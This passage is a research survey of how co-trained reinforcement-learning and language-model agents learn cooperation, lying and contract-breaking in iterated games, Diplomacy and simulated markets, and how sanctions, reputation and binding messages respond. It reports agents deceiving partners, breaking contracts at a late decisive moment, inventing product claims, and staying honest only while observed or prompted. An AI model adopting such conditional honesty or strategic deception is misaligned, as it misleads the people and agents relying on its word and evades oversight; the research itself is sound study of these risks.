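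Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a formula that helps explain the failure. In their mathematical model, an agent's degree of reciprocity is how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected. Each additional act of cooperation costs the agent *c*, gives the partner *b*, and brings back *b* times the partner's reciprocity. When *b* is twice *c*, cooperation therefore benefits the agent only if the partner is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

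Agents that start with random policies have an average reciprocity of about zero. They learn to cooperate less at first, and they may all be defecting before any has learned to respond to what its partner does. For the same reason, a seller won't learn honesty from a buyer that has not yet learned to punish lies.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, called LOLA, has each agent adjust its policy to earn more against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step, rather than against the partner's current policy, as an ordinary learner does.

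Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run rewards. The ordinary learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while the LOLA agent increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that would most quickly raise V₂. That step depends on θ₁ because what the partner learns depends on how the first agent treats it. The LOLA update therefore has an extra term, which multiplies the effect of the partner's policy on the first agent's reward by the effect of the first agent's policy on the partner's next step.

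The extra term makes reciprocity worth learning. If the first agent cooperates only after its partner has cooperated, the partner's next learning step makes it more cooperative, which raises the first agent's reward. Ordinary learning gives the first agent no credit for this effect.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for full cooperation. Most learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for ordinary learners. The average rewards are clearer evidence of cooperation, because the 20.8% can hardly be the share of ordinary learners' runs that ended in cooperation. If a fifth of those runs had earned −1 per round, the ordinary learners' average would have been higher, at about −1.8.

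The method worked less well under more realistic conditions. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also tested neural networks on a coin-collecting game in which taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters. A designer who trains both agents can supply those parameters, but an agent won't have them for unfamiliar partners.

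LOLA also gives an agent an advantage over partners that lack it. A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner averaged −1.28, compared with −1.54 for its partner. Learning to influence a partner can therefore lead to exploitation as well as cooperation, depending on whether the partner can do the same.

More recent work has produced cooperation without having agents predict their partners' learning steps. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, 2,500 agents learn simultaneously from games against the whole population. When they shared one learning rate, they ended up always defecting. When their rates varied widely, they reached generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after a partner cooperates and sometimes after a partner defects. In both cases, the agents first stopped forgiving defection. By then, the slow learners in the varied population had kept more of their initial tendency to return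 cooperation, and there were enough of them to make cooperation more rewarding than defection. Agents in this model learn from exact gradients and send no messages, so the result would still need to be tested on neural networks.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) varied the partners instead. Its neural networks played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to learn to identify it and adapt during the game. A partner can push an agent that adapts this quickly towards cooperating on unequal terms. When both agents adapted and pushed each other in this way, they ended up cooperating. Without the fixed strategies, or with a label identifying each partner, the networks ended up in mutual defection.

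### Language models that learned greed before lying

LOLA requires too much computation for large language models because the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used Advantage Alignment, a related method that requires less computation, to train language models together by reinforcement learning. One of their games includes free-form messages.

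In the game Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both agents then see each other's hands and requests, so either can discover a lie and respond in the next round. They earn the most together by reporting their hands truthfully and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

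Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents reported their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins anyway. Their lie rate would have looked excellent, even though the messages had stopped affecting the outcome. The agents were probably honest because lying could gain them nothing from a partner that asked for all the coins regardless of the messages it received.

The same kind of training did produce lies when the partner was more trusting. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and its partner should ask for less. The larger model went along with this, and its reward fell as the small model's rose.

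Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment adds the partner's advantage, multiplied by a running total of the agent's own recent advantages. Training then strengthens actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. It needs the partner's rewards only during training.

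The table shows average rewards per round for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. "Shared reward" agents learned to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Ordinary learning | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward | Ordinary learning | 17.5 | 50.6 |
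| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary learning | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on a shared reward works best if every agent receives it, but greedy partners exploit agents trained this way. The Advantage Alignment agents gained less than the maximum possible but lost little to greedy partners. Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent by ordinary reinforcement learning against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. It learned to cooperate, so ordinary learning can find the cooperative outcome if the partner already punishes greed.

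The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behavior, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The results also mainly concern rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about lying.

Piche and colleagues used games of fixed length and report no difference between these and games of random length. In their setting, a fixed end therefore doesn't seem to have caused the unravelling that theory predicts. An experiment with a longer game shows that an agent may behave differently when it can tell the end is near.

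### Contracts in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies broken promises in the seven-player game that Cicero played. Its agents, built at DeepMind, negotiated through formal contracts rather than in ordinary language. Each contract limited what two players could do on the next turn, so anyone could check whether their moves complied.

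The experiments used two negotiation protocols, Mutual Proposal and Propose-Choose. In Mutual Proposal, a pair of agents could agree only to peace, which meant that neither would move into a province the other occupied or into one of the other's supply centres, the provinces that decide who wins. In Propose-Choose, agents proposed contracts that specified exact moves for both sides. Each agent then chose one contract from those it had made or received, and a contract took effect only if both sides chose it.

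An agent judged a contract by simulating the next turn many times and estimating each player's chance of winning afterwards. Under Mutual Proposal, the agent offered peace if peace improved its own chances. Under Propose-Choose, it scored a contract by multiplying the two sides' gains over what each could expect without that deal. This score favours contracts that benefit both sides, which the other side is more likely to accept.

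At first, every agent had to keep its contracts. Negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Both kinds of agent used the same neural networks, so the difference came from the ability to make agreements.

Kramár and colleagues then added agents that could break their contracts. A Simple Deviator negotiates like the others but ignores its contracts when it chooses a move. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply, and breaks the contract if its best move overall looks even slightly better than its best move that keeps the contract. Deviators won up to two or three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

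A breach here isn't necessarily a lie, because a Conditional Deviator decides whether to comply only after it has made the agreement.

### Cutting off contact and fighting back

Kramár and colleagues tested two responses to a breach, both lasting for the rest of the game. A Binary Negotiator stops making contracts with any agent that has broken one with it. The offender loses the benefit of later agreements, which corresponds to *L* in the condition above. This response greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and eliminated it in some mixtures of agents. Deviators could still win more often when few Binary Negotiators were playing.

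A Sanctioning Agent goes further and changes its objective. Before a breach, it chooses the move that gives it the highest estimated chance of winning. Afterwards, it maximises its own chance minus α times the offender's, with α set to 1.

For example, suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the offender 30%, while another gives them 18% and 22%. With α at 1, the moves score −10 and −4, so the agent picks the second, which lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points and the offender's by 8. With α at 0, it would pick the first.

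Sanctions were a much stronger defence. Whenever Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Sanctioning Agents keep their own contracts and behave like ordinary negotiators until a partner breaks one, so they give up nothing while everyone complies. They punish only breaches of their own contracts and do not tell third parties about offenders.

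### An agent tuned against the sanctions

Conditional Deviators are easy to deter because they break contracts for tiny gains and provoke punishment early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until breaking one would gain it more than a set threshold and its opponents' strength has fallen below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. To choose the thresholds, the researchers tested many pairs of values, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents, and looked for the pair that won most often.

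| Best version of the Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over Sanctioning Agents in how often it won | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage is tiny. With seven equally strong players, each wins about 14% of games, so winning 1.7% more often adds about a quarter of a percentage point. The true advantage may be even smaller, because chance alone would typically shift the comparison by more than 1% over 40,000 games, and these figures come from the best of many threshold pairs.

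The agent's honesty is conditional. It keeps its contracts while it has little to gain by breaking them or while its victims could still hurt it. Its behaviour changes when *g* becomes large or the remaining punishment becomes small, and both tend to happen late in a game. The average breach came about 20 turns before the end, so the agent wasn't just waiting for the last turn. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes similarly keep their promises until one decisive late betrayal.

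The 99.8% figure also counts every contract equally, although the agent broke contracts when a breach was worth most. It won more than half of the games in which it broke one. Part of that success must come from its position, since it broke contracts only when its opponents were weak. Even so, the rare breaches mattered far more than the average contract, and an audit of a small random sample could easily miss them.

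These experiments offer only limited evidence about co-trained agents. The networks had learned to play Diplomacy without communication, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, and they stayed frozen during the experiments. The researchers wrote the rules for negotiating, breaking contracts and punishing by hand. Only the Learned Deviator's two thresholds adapted, and the Sanctioning Agents never adapted to it. A network free to change its whole policy might find better moments to break a contract, or learn to propose contracts that looked fair but left its partner vulnerable. The results show that sanctions remove most of the profit from one simple family of strategies, but not that they make learning agents honest.

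### Who pays for the punishment

If the agents could learn whether to punish, training might remove the sanctions and make breaches profitable again. A Sanctioning Agent punishes after the breach has happened, and punishing lowers its own chance of winning, so each agent would do better if the others did the punishing.

Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one, because the agents have some incentive to break contracts themselves and to stop punishing when it puts them at a disadvantage. That disadvantage grows as more agents break their contracts, which weakens the defence. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, warn that this could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same agents play several games against each other, or adding a system of trust and reputation.

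A designer could also keep the punishment rule fixed while everything else learns, as these experiments in effect did. This protects the sanctions only while the designer controls the agents that impose them.

### Punishment that pays the punisher

Another way to sustain punishment is to make it profitable. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulates a population in which agents gain by punishing liars. Successful signalling strategies spread because new agents copy them. The agents don't train networks or remember past encounters.

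The model is inspired by paper wasps, whose facial markings signal how aggressive they are. It has 3,000 agents in three castes, which differ in fighting strength and initial resources. Each agent signals a caste, truthfully or not, and 85% begin as liars. A weak agent may pretend to be strong to scare off rivals, and a strong one may pretend to be weak to attract victims. When two agents meet, one of them sees the other's signal and decides whether to fight or flee. The higher caste wins a fight, and within a caste the agent with more resources wins.

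The winner takes resources from the loser, and takes more if the loser lied. In the harshest setting, a winner from the lowest caste takes 25% from an honest loser and 50% from a liar. The shares are 50% and 75% for the middle caste, and 75% and 100% for the top caste. When an agent runs out of resources, a new one replaces it and copies the signalling strategy of the richer of two randomly chosen members of its caste.

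Under the harshest setting, lying almost disappeared over two million encounters. With all the settings halved, it vanished from the middle caste but persisted in the other two. About a third of the top caste still lied at the end, and they held three to four times as many resources as its honest members. Clark and Kimbrough conclude that moderate punishment can leave a stable mixture in which most signals are honest enough to be worth attending to and some agents profit by lying.

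The results are stronger evidence that the mixture occurs than that it is stable. Lying in the top caste was still declining when the runs with halved settings ended, so it might have kept falling. Halving the settings also reduced the agents' initial resources, the amount they lost by fleeing and the amounts taken from honest losers, so punishment was not the only change. In the mildest condition, with every setting at a tenth of its original value, the top caste did not become more honest. But on average only one of its roughly 1,000 members died and was replaced, so a different strategy had almost no opportunity to spread.

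The castes differ because a liar incurs the extra penalty only when it loses a fight, and members of the top caste can lose only to one another. They therefore escape most of the punishment. The Learned Deviator avoids punishment in a similar way, by waiting for its opponents to weaken before it breaks a contract.

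## Reputation that spreads through a population

Punishment by a cheated partner, such as the sanctions Kramár and colleagues tested in Diplomacy, deters a liar only if the two meet again. In a large market, a seller can deceive one buyer and move on to the next. Reputation is a record of an agent's past conduct available to agents who did not witness it, so buyers can refuse to deal with a dishonest seller they have never met.

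*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses reputation in a mathematical model where no two agents meet twice. In each round, a donor can give up *c* to provide its partner with a larger benefit *b*. Donors become recipients in the next round, with new partners. If only the two agents involved see what the donor did, selfish agents never give. If everyone sees it, donors can refuse anyone who has refused others. A donor that gives then loses *c* now but gains *b* one round later, so giving can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. The same threshold applies if only the recipient sees the donor's choice and truthfully announces it.

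Reputation leaves two problems of repeated play unsolved. Zhu and colleagues show that giving still breaks down if the agents know which round is the last, and that everyone refusing to give remains an equilibrium even in an endless game.

### The chance that a lie becomes known

In the honesty condition for two fixed partners, the gain *g* from a lie had to be no larger than the later losses *L*, weighted by *d*. When partners change, the liar suffers those losses only if later partners learn of the lie. If the chance of that is *q*, the lie is unprofitable when

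*g* ≤ *q* × *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

With a gain of 3, a later loss of 1 per round and *d* = 0.9, the later losses add up to 9, so *q* must be at least one third.

A lie becomes known only after several steps, any of which can fail. Suppose buyers notice 80% of lies and report 75% of those they notice, and 60% of the reports reach and convince later partners. Then *q* is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is barely enough to make lying unprofitable. If that 60% drops to 50%, *q* is 0.3 and lying is profitable.

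The minimum *q* also depends on timing. If a lie stays on the record for only ten rounds, the losses add up to 5.9 instead of 9, and *q* must be at least 0.51. If the record is permanent but appears five rounds late, the losses add up to 5.3 and *q* must be at least 0.56, or higher if the agent uses the delay to lie again.

### Designing the record

A designer has to make six choices, roughly in the order below, and each can change *q*, *L* or how long the loss lasts.

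Reputation depends on someone observing the agents' conduct. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), each agent judges only the agents it can see. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace that relies on buyers' complaints. Some deceived buyers never complain and some satisfied ones complain by mistake, so some lies go undetected and some honest sellers come under suspicion.

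The designer also decides what to record. Wu and Silva's agents record whether others cooperate, which doesn't show whether they tell the truth. A record meant to deter lying has to store both what an agent claimed and what turned out to be true, so someone has to find out the truth eventually.

Wu and Silva's agents combine reports in two steps. Each agent first takes a weighted average of its old opinion of another agent and its latest judgement, which is +1 or −1. If the old opinion has a weight of 0.9, one bad act lowers a perfect opinion from 1 to 0.8. The agent then averages the result with nearby agents' opinions.

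Wu and Silva vary access to the record by changing the distance over which agents share opinions, from zero, where each agent knows only its own opinions, to the whole population. Wider access raises *q*, but it also spreads mistakes further.

Reputation systems differ in how long old ratings count. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps permanent counts of good and bad ratings, so a seller with a thousand good ratings can collect ten bad ones and still have 99% approval. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) counts only a seller's last ten votes. The score therefore falls faster after new lies, but ten good votes erase the effect of old ones.

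A designer can add reputation to an agent's reward or just let agents observe it. If they just observe it, a liar loses reward only when others refuse to deal with it. Adding reputation to the reward penalizes a liar even when no other agent reacts. This works more like a penalty from the designer than a sanction from other agents, and it lasts only as long as the designer controls the reward.

### Reinforcement learners that share opinions

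Wu and Silva co-trained agents, each with its own neural network. In one experiment, 15 agents played a group version of the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds. Each round, they were randomly divided into groups of five, and each agent chose either to cooperate with its whole group or to defect against it. Two cooperators earned 2 each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector faced a cooperator, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator earned 0. Observers always approved of cooperation, but they condemned defection only if they had cooperated themselves. Before acting, each agent saw its own reputation and its opinions of the others in its group.

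The agents learned to defect without reputation, but cooperated in about 95% of rounds with it. The distance over which they shared opinions made little difference. Wu and Silva suggest that this is because each agent sees four others in every round and has soon seen most of the population first-hand.

Sharing mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples. Apples grow back only where others remain nearby, and agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50. With reputation, the harvest exceeded 110 even when agents kept their opinions of each other to themselves, and it rose further as they shared those opinions more widely. Sharing with everyone also made the harvests less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that under full sharing, an agent with a bad reputation became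 a target for the whole population and had little chance to recover.

These results are weaker evidence of refusal by strangers than they seem, because Wu and Silva also add each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward in every round. In a group of cooperators, an agent gains 1 per round by defecting but can lose up to 2 per round as its reputation falls from 1 to −1. This addition alone could make cooperation more rewarding than defection, even if no other agent reacted. The reputation score also averages opinions across the whole population, including opinions that the agents never share. The comparison group had neither the extra reward nor any information about reputations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the information.

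Wu and Silva measured cooperation and not honesty. The only messages are the agents' opinions, and the program passes these on truthfully.

### Language models that gossip

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which language models write the reputation record themselves, with no change to their weights. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and notes how others probably see the agent itself. It may then gossip about the partner to a listener of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility based on the gossiper's reputation and on how much earlier gossip the listener found unbelievable. Agents use the partner scores to decide which partners to keep.

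Ren and colleagues tested 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some prompted to be selfish and some to be cooperative, in three settings: the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary programme to save electricity, and an investment game. In the investment game, an agent proposed how to split the proceeds, and once its partner had invested, it could keep to the split or break it. The table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

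| | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving electricity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputations based on first-hand experience account for most of the improvement. Adding gossip raised the rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as large as the uncertainty Ren and colleagues report. So the experiment shows that agents cooperate more when they keep records and choose their partners, but it is weak evidence that spreading those records helps.

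Only the investment game tests promises, and agents with RepuNet kept nearly all of the agreements they made in it. Ren and colleagues did not record what the agents intended when they made those agreements, so the result concerns broken promises rather than lies.

### More survivors, but no fewer lies

Collective outcomes can improve without agents becoming more honest. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 GPT-5 mini agents build up industry and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. Each turn, an agent could attack one neighbour and declare whom, if anyone, it would attack next. In some runs, agents also saw how well each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. The agents adapted only through their prompts.

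Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did next:

| Declaration | Next action | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace |
| Attack on A | Attack on A | Honest threat |
| Attack on A | No attack | Bluff |
| Attack on A | Attack on B | Diversion |
| No attack | Attack | Backstab |

By this count, 44% of declarations were dishonest when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it allowed lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs never made up more than about 2%. These rates include honest changes of plan, because the method compares declarations only with later actions.

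Giving agents a memory of their neighbours' truthfulness raised the average survival rate from 26% to 32% without permission to lie, and from 40% to 47% with it. The share of runs ending in extinction fell from 13% to zero. The overall lie rate hardly changed, although backstabs, already rare, became rarer. Survival was not a reliable sign of honesty in these runs, because permission to lie raised it by more than memory did.

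The condition above suggests one reason memory didn't reduce lying. Agents in this game don't trade and can't choose new neighbours, so they can't punish a known liar by refusing to trade or by leaving. They can ignore its declarations or attack it, but if they rarely attack because of a lie, *L* is close to zero and even a perfect record of who lied won't deter lying.

### False reports and mutual praise

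When agents write the record, they can also falsify it. In Zhu and colleagues' model, cooperation collapses if recipients lie about what donors did. Even a few false reports can distort an average rating. If ten agents have a perfect opinion of a seller but three of them falsely report −1, the average falls from 1 to 0.4. The median would still be 1, but it would also ignore honest reports from three victims of a seller that cheats only a few of its buyers.

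Zhu and colleagues have language-model agents check gossip against the agents' own experience, and report that cooperation survived both untruthful gossip and colluding gossipers. RepuNet's credibility ratings serve a similar purpose. However, these safeguards also lead agents to discount true warnings, especially from strangers, which lowers *q*.

Mistaken complaints harm honest sellers. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues ignore complaints up to a limit slightly above the rate that honest sellers attract. Honest sellers then kept all of their sales, compared with 89% under the same penalty without this allowance. However, the allowance also lets a perfectly calculating seller stay just under the limit and mislead about 2% of buyers in the standard setting, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When Yang and colleagues told language models to exploit the limit, the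 models lied far too often to stay under it and lost their reputations.

Agents can also inflate one another's records with praise. In RepuNet's electricity setting, about 90% of gossip was positive even though nobody had asked for praise, so a group of agents that vouched for one another would not have stood out. Listeners also trust gossip more when it comes from an agent with a good reputation, so the members' inflated reputations would make their praise more believable. A designer could count praise only after a confirmed transaction and give less weight to repeated praise between the same agents. But RepuNet's cooperative agents formed tight clusters of regular partners, so discounting repeated praise would hurt them too.

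### New identities

A bad record does not deter an offender who can easily start again under a new name. Karten and colleagues simulated a used-car market over 50 rounds, with language models as the 12 sellers and 12 buyers. A single operator controlled up to nine of the seller accounts and sold only poor cars, which it described as better ones. When an account's share of positive votes fell below 0.3, the operator replaced the account with a new one that started at 0.8.

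With three accounts, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue, and with nine it took between 10% and 17%. Buyers limited the damage partly by buying less. They made about ten bids per round when the operator had three accounts and six when it had nine, although there were also fewer honest sellers to buy from in the nine-account case.

The usual remedy is to charge newcomers a fee or trust them less at first, which penalizes honest newcomers equally. A liar that can start again under a new identity never loses more than this penalty. In the earlier example, with *q* at one third, the penalty must be at least 9 to deter a lie that gains 3. If newcomers earn 1 less per round for their first ten rounds, the penalty is only 5.9, which is enough only if *q* is at least 0.51.

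Karten and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a buyer to be more suspicious, while the other agents stayed fixed. The buyer's detection rate for the operator's accounts rose from 88% to 92%. During training, its purchase rate from honest sellers varied between 17% and 33%, so it seems to have passed up many good offers, though the limit of one purchase per round may explain part of this.

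### Good conduct only while observed

An agent can also learn to behave well only when its conduct will affect its reputation. In Harvest, Wu and Silva's agents judge only what happens within five tiles of them, so an agent could strip a patch of apples far from the others without harming its reputation. Wu and Silva did not test whether any agents did this.

Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of conditional honesty, meaning truthfulness that lasts only while lying is likely to be caught and punished. Language-model sellers wrote product listings on a simulated platform, and the researchers checked the sellers' added claims against catalogue records that the platform never saw. Losing reputation and sales barely changed how often the sellers invented features. They invented fewer when, after each fall in their score, the prompt also included a note telling them to reconsider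 what might have caused it. Once the score recovered, the note disappeared and the false claims returned.

Keeping the note in the prompt for the rest of the run made the improvement last, but about 20% of the features added by Llama 3.3 70B and 16% of those added by Gemma 3 27B were still false. Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty. That interpretation is open to doubt because the penalty did almost nothing without the note, which may simply have hinted at what to change. The sellers' weights were also fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning the penalty would directly affect the reward used to train them.

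A good reputation may reduce scrutiny. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers complain less often about lies from trusted sellers, so *q* falls as reputation rises. To compensate, they penalize the most trusted sellers up to 4.6 times as heavily for the same excess of complaints. But a burst of mistaken complaints that exceeds the limit then does the most harm to sellers with the best records.

Reputation also matters less to an agent that is about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Longer records don't help here, because the agent won't be there to suffer the loss.

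For conduct that nobody sees, the designer can add random checks that the agent cannot predict. In the example with *d* = 0.9, the designer would need to check at least one in three messages from an agent that is never otherwise observed. Checking that often could take substantial resources in a large population, and it works only if the check can establish what was true.

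## Verifiable, binding and costly messages

Sanctions and reputation act on a liar only after someone discovers the lie and responds. A designer can also change the messages themselves, so that the receiver has good reason to believe them on arrival. The receiver can check a verifiable message before acting, as when a seller attaches an inspection report that it can withhold but can't forge. The platform enforces a binding message, so the sender has to do what it said. A message is a costly signal if a sender would lose more than it gained by sending it falsely. Researchers have co-trained agents that can send binding messages, but most work on verifiable and costly messages consists of mathematical models.

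### Binding offers and free symbols

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of binding messages and cheap talk. They co-trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value for each kind of item, from 0 to 10 per unit. The agents took turns choosing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied randomly between 4 and 10 turns, so the agents couldn't tell which turn was the last.

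The experiment had two channels, and the researchers could open or close each. The first showed each agent the division of items the other proposed. These proposals were verifiable and binding, because the receiver saw the exact terms and accepting put them into effect. The second channel carried cheap talk, in strings of up to six symbols that had no meaning at the start. When only this channel was open, an agent had to accept or reject a division it couldn't see. Self-interested agents received the value of their own items as their reward, while prosocial agents received the pair's total.

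The table gives the average joint reward as a share of the maximum possible, over 20 training runs.

| Open channels | Self-interested pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals and symbols | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

For self-interested pairs, proposals alone worked about as well as both channels together. The middle half of the scores lay between 0.81 and 0.95 in both conditions, and with proposals each agent got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Pairs with only symbols did no better than pairs with no channel, and one agent or the other took everything. Their joint score was still 0.75, because the agent that took everything got the full value the pool had for it.

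Prosocial pairs did best with the free symbols. Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the agents' private values from their messages. For self-interested pairs, the classifiers correctly predicted 21% of the first agent's values and 25% of the second's, compared with 20% by chance. For prosocial pairs, the figures were 26% and 81%. The second agent had learned to send its values, and the first had learned to work out the best division from them.

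The experiment can't show which property of the proposals mattered, because they were both verifiable and binding. Strictly speaking, it also didn't suppress lying. The self-interested agents' strings mostly repeated a single symbol, so they contained no false claims to count, and the proposals contained no claims about the sender's values. Agents could still bluff with their offers. The first agent's opening demand was worth 0.24 more to it than its final share, and the second agent's was worth 0.18 more.

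The advantage of proposals also depended on the agents not knowing when the game would end. When they knew they had exactly ten turns, self-interested pairs averaged 0.76 with proposals and 0.74 with symbols. According to Cao and colleagues, one agent could wait until the end and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept. Pairs with no channel averaged only 0.23 in that version, so the symbols may have helped somewhat.

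Prosocial training made cheap talk useful, but it also made agents easy to exploit. When Cao and colleagues trained a self-interested agent against a mixed group, in several conditions the agent took everything it valued from the prosocial members.

Later research has mostly supported the contrast. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a 2019 study in which cheap talk also failed among self-interested agents, this time in games with many steps. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that partly competing agents can learn to communicate with standard learning algorithms, in proportion to how much their interests overlap. This finding fits Crawford and Sobel's theory better than it fits a strict division between selfish and prosocial agents.

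### Commitments that agents choose

Agents can also choose when to be bound. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) divides each round into three stages. Each agent first proposes an action it will take. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any agent declines, all of them act freely.

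In the prisoner's dilemma, conditional commitment makes cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round. An agent can propose to cooperate, then commit only if its partner has proposed the same. If the partner declines in order to defect, the agent is free to defect too, so the partner gains nothing by declining.

The design also makes a false proposal useless. An agent could propose cooperation, decline to commit and then defect, but the policy that chooses its partner's free action takes only the state of the game as input, so the proposal can't influence that action. The agents learn to make proposals that others will commit to, and this learning requires access to the others' policies or estimates of them. They earned more than several kinds of co-trained agents without this method, including independent learners, but that result doesn't show whether they lied less.

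Contracts can instead penalize agents for breaking a promise. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), co-trained agents propose contracts that transfer reward between them, and any agent can veto a contract. One contract makes an agent that defects transfer 1.5 of its reward to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, this penalty would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Defecting against a cooperator would give −1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating against a defector would also give −1.5, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection. The contracts led to nearly optimal results in several games.

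Binding messages make honest agents less flexible. If a road closes on Monday, a seller bound to deliver on Tuesday can't wait until Wednesday, even if the buyer wouldn't mind. A contract could allow for the closure, but only if somebody foresees it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract over actions must cover every combination of actions in every state, and that agents may pay to write a new one at every step.

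### When silence counts as bad news

The ban on false statements discussed earlier did nothing about a seller that kept quiet. Verifiable messages can force that seller to speak, but the argument is theoretical and depends on how buyers interpret silence.

Suppose the quality of items again varies evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay ten times the quality they expect. Each seller has a report stating its item's true score, which it can show or withhold. If every seller withheld its report, buyers would expect 0.5 and pay 5. Every seller with a score above 0.5 would then do better by showing its report. A seller with a score of 0.8, for example, would receive 8. Buyers would infer that the sellers still withholding reports had scores below 0.5, and would expect 0.25 from them. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now do better by showing their reports, which would lower the estimate to 0.125.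 This continues until only the seller with the worst item has nothing to gain by showing its report.

Co-trained buyers would have to learn this interpretation from bad purchases. While they still assume that a silent seller's item is average, sellers with bad items can profit from keeping quiet.

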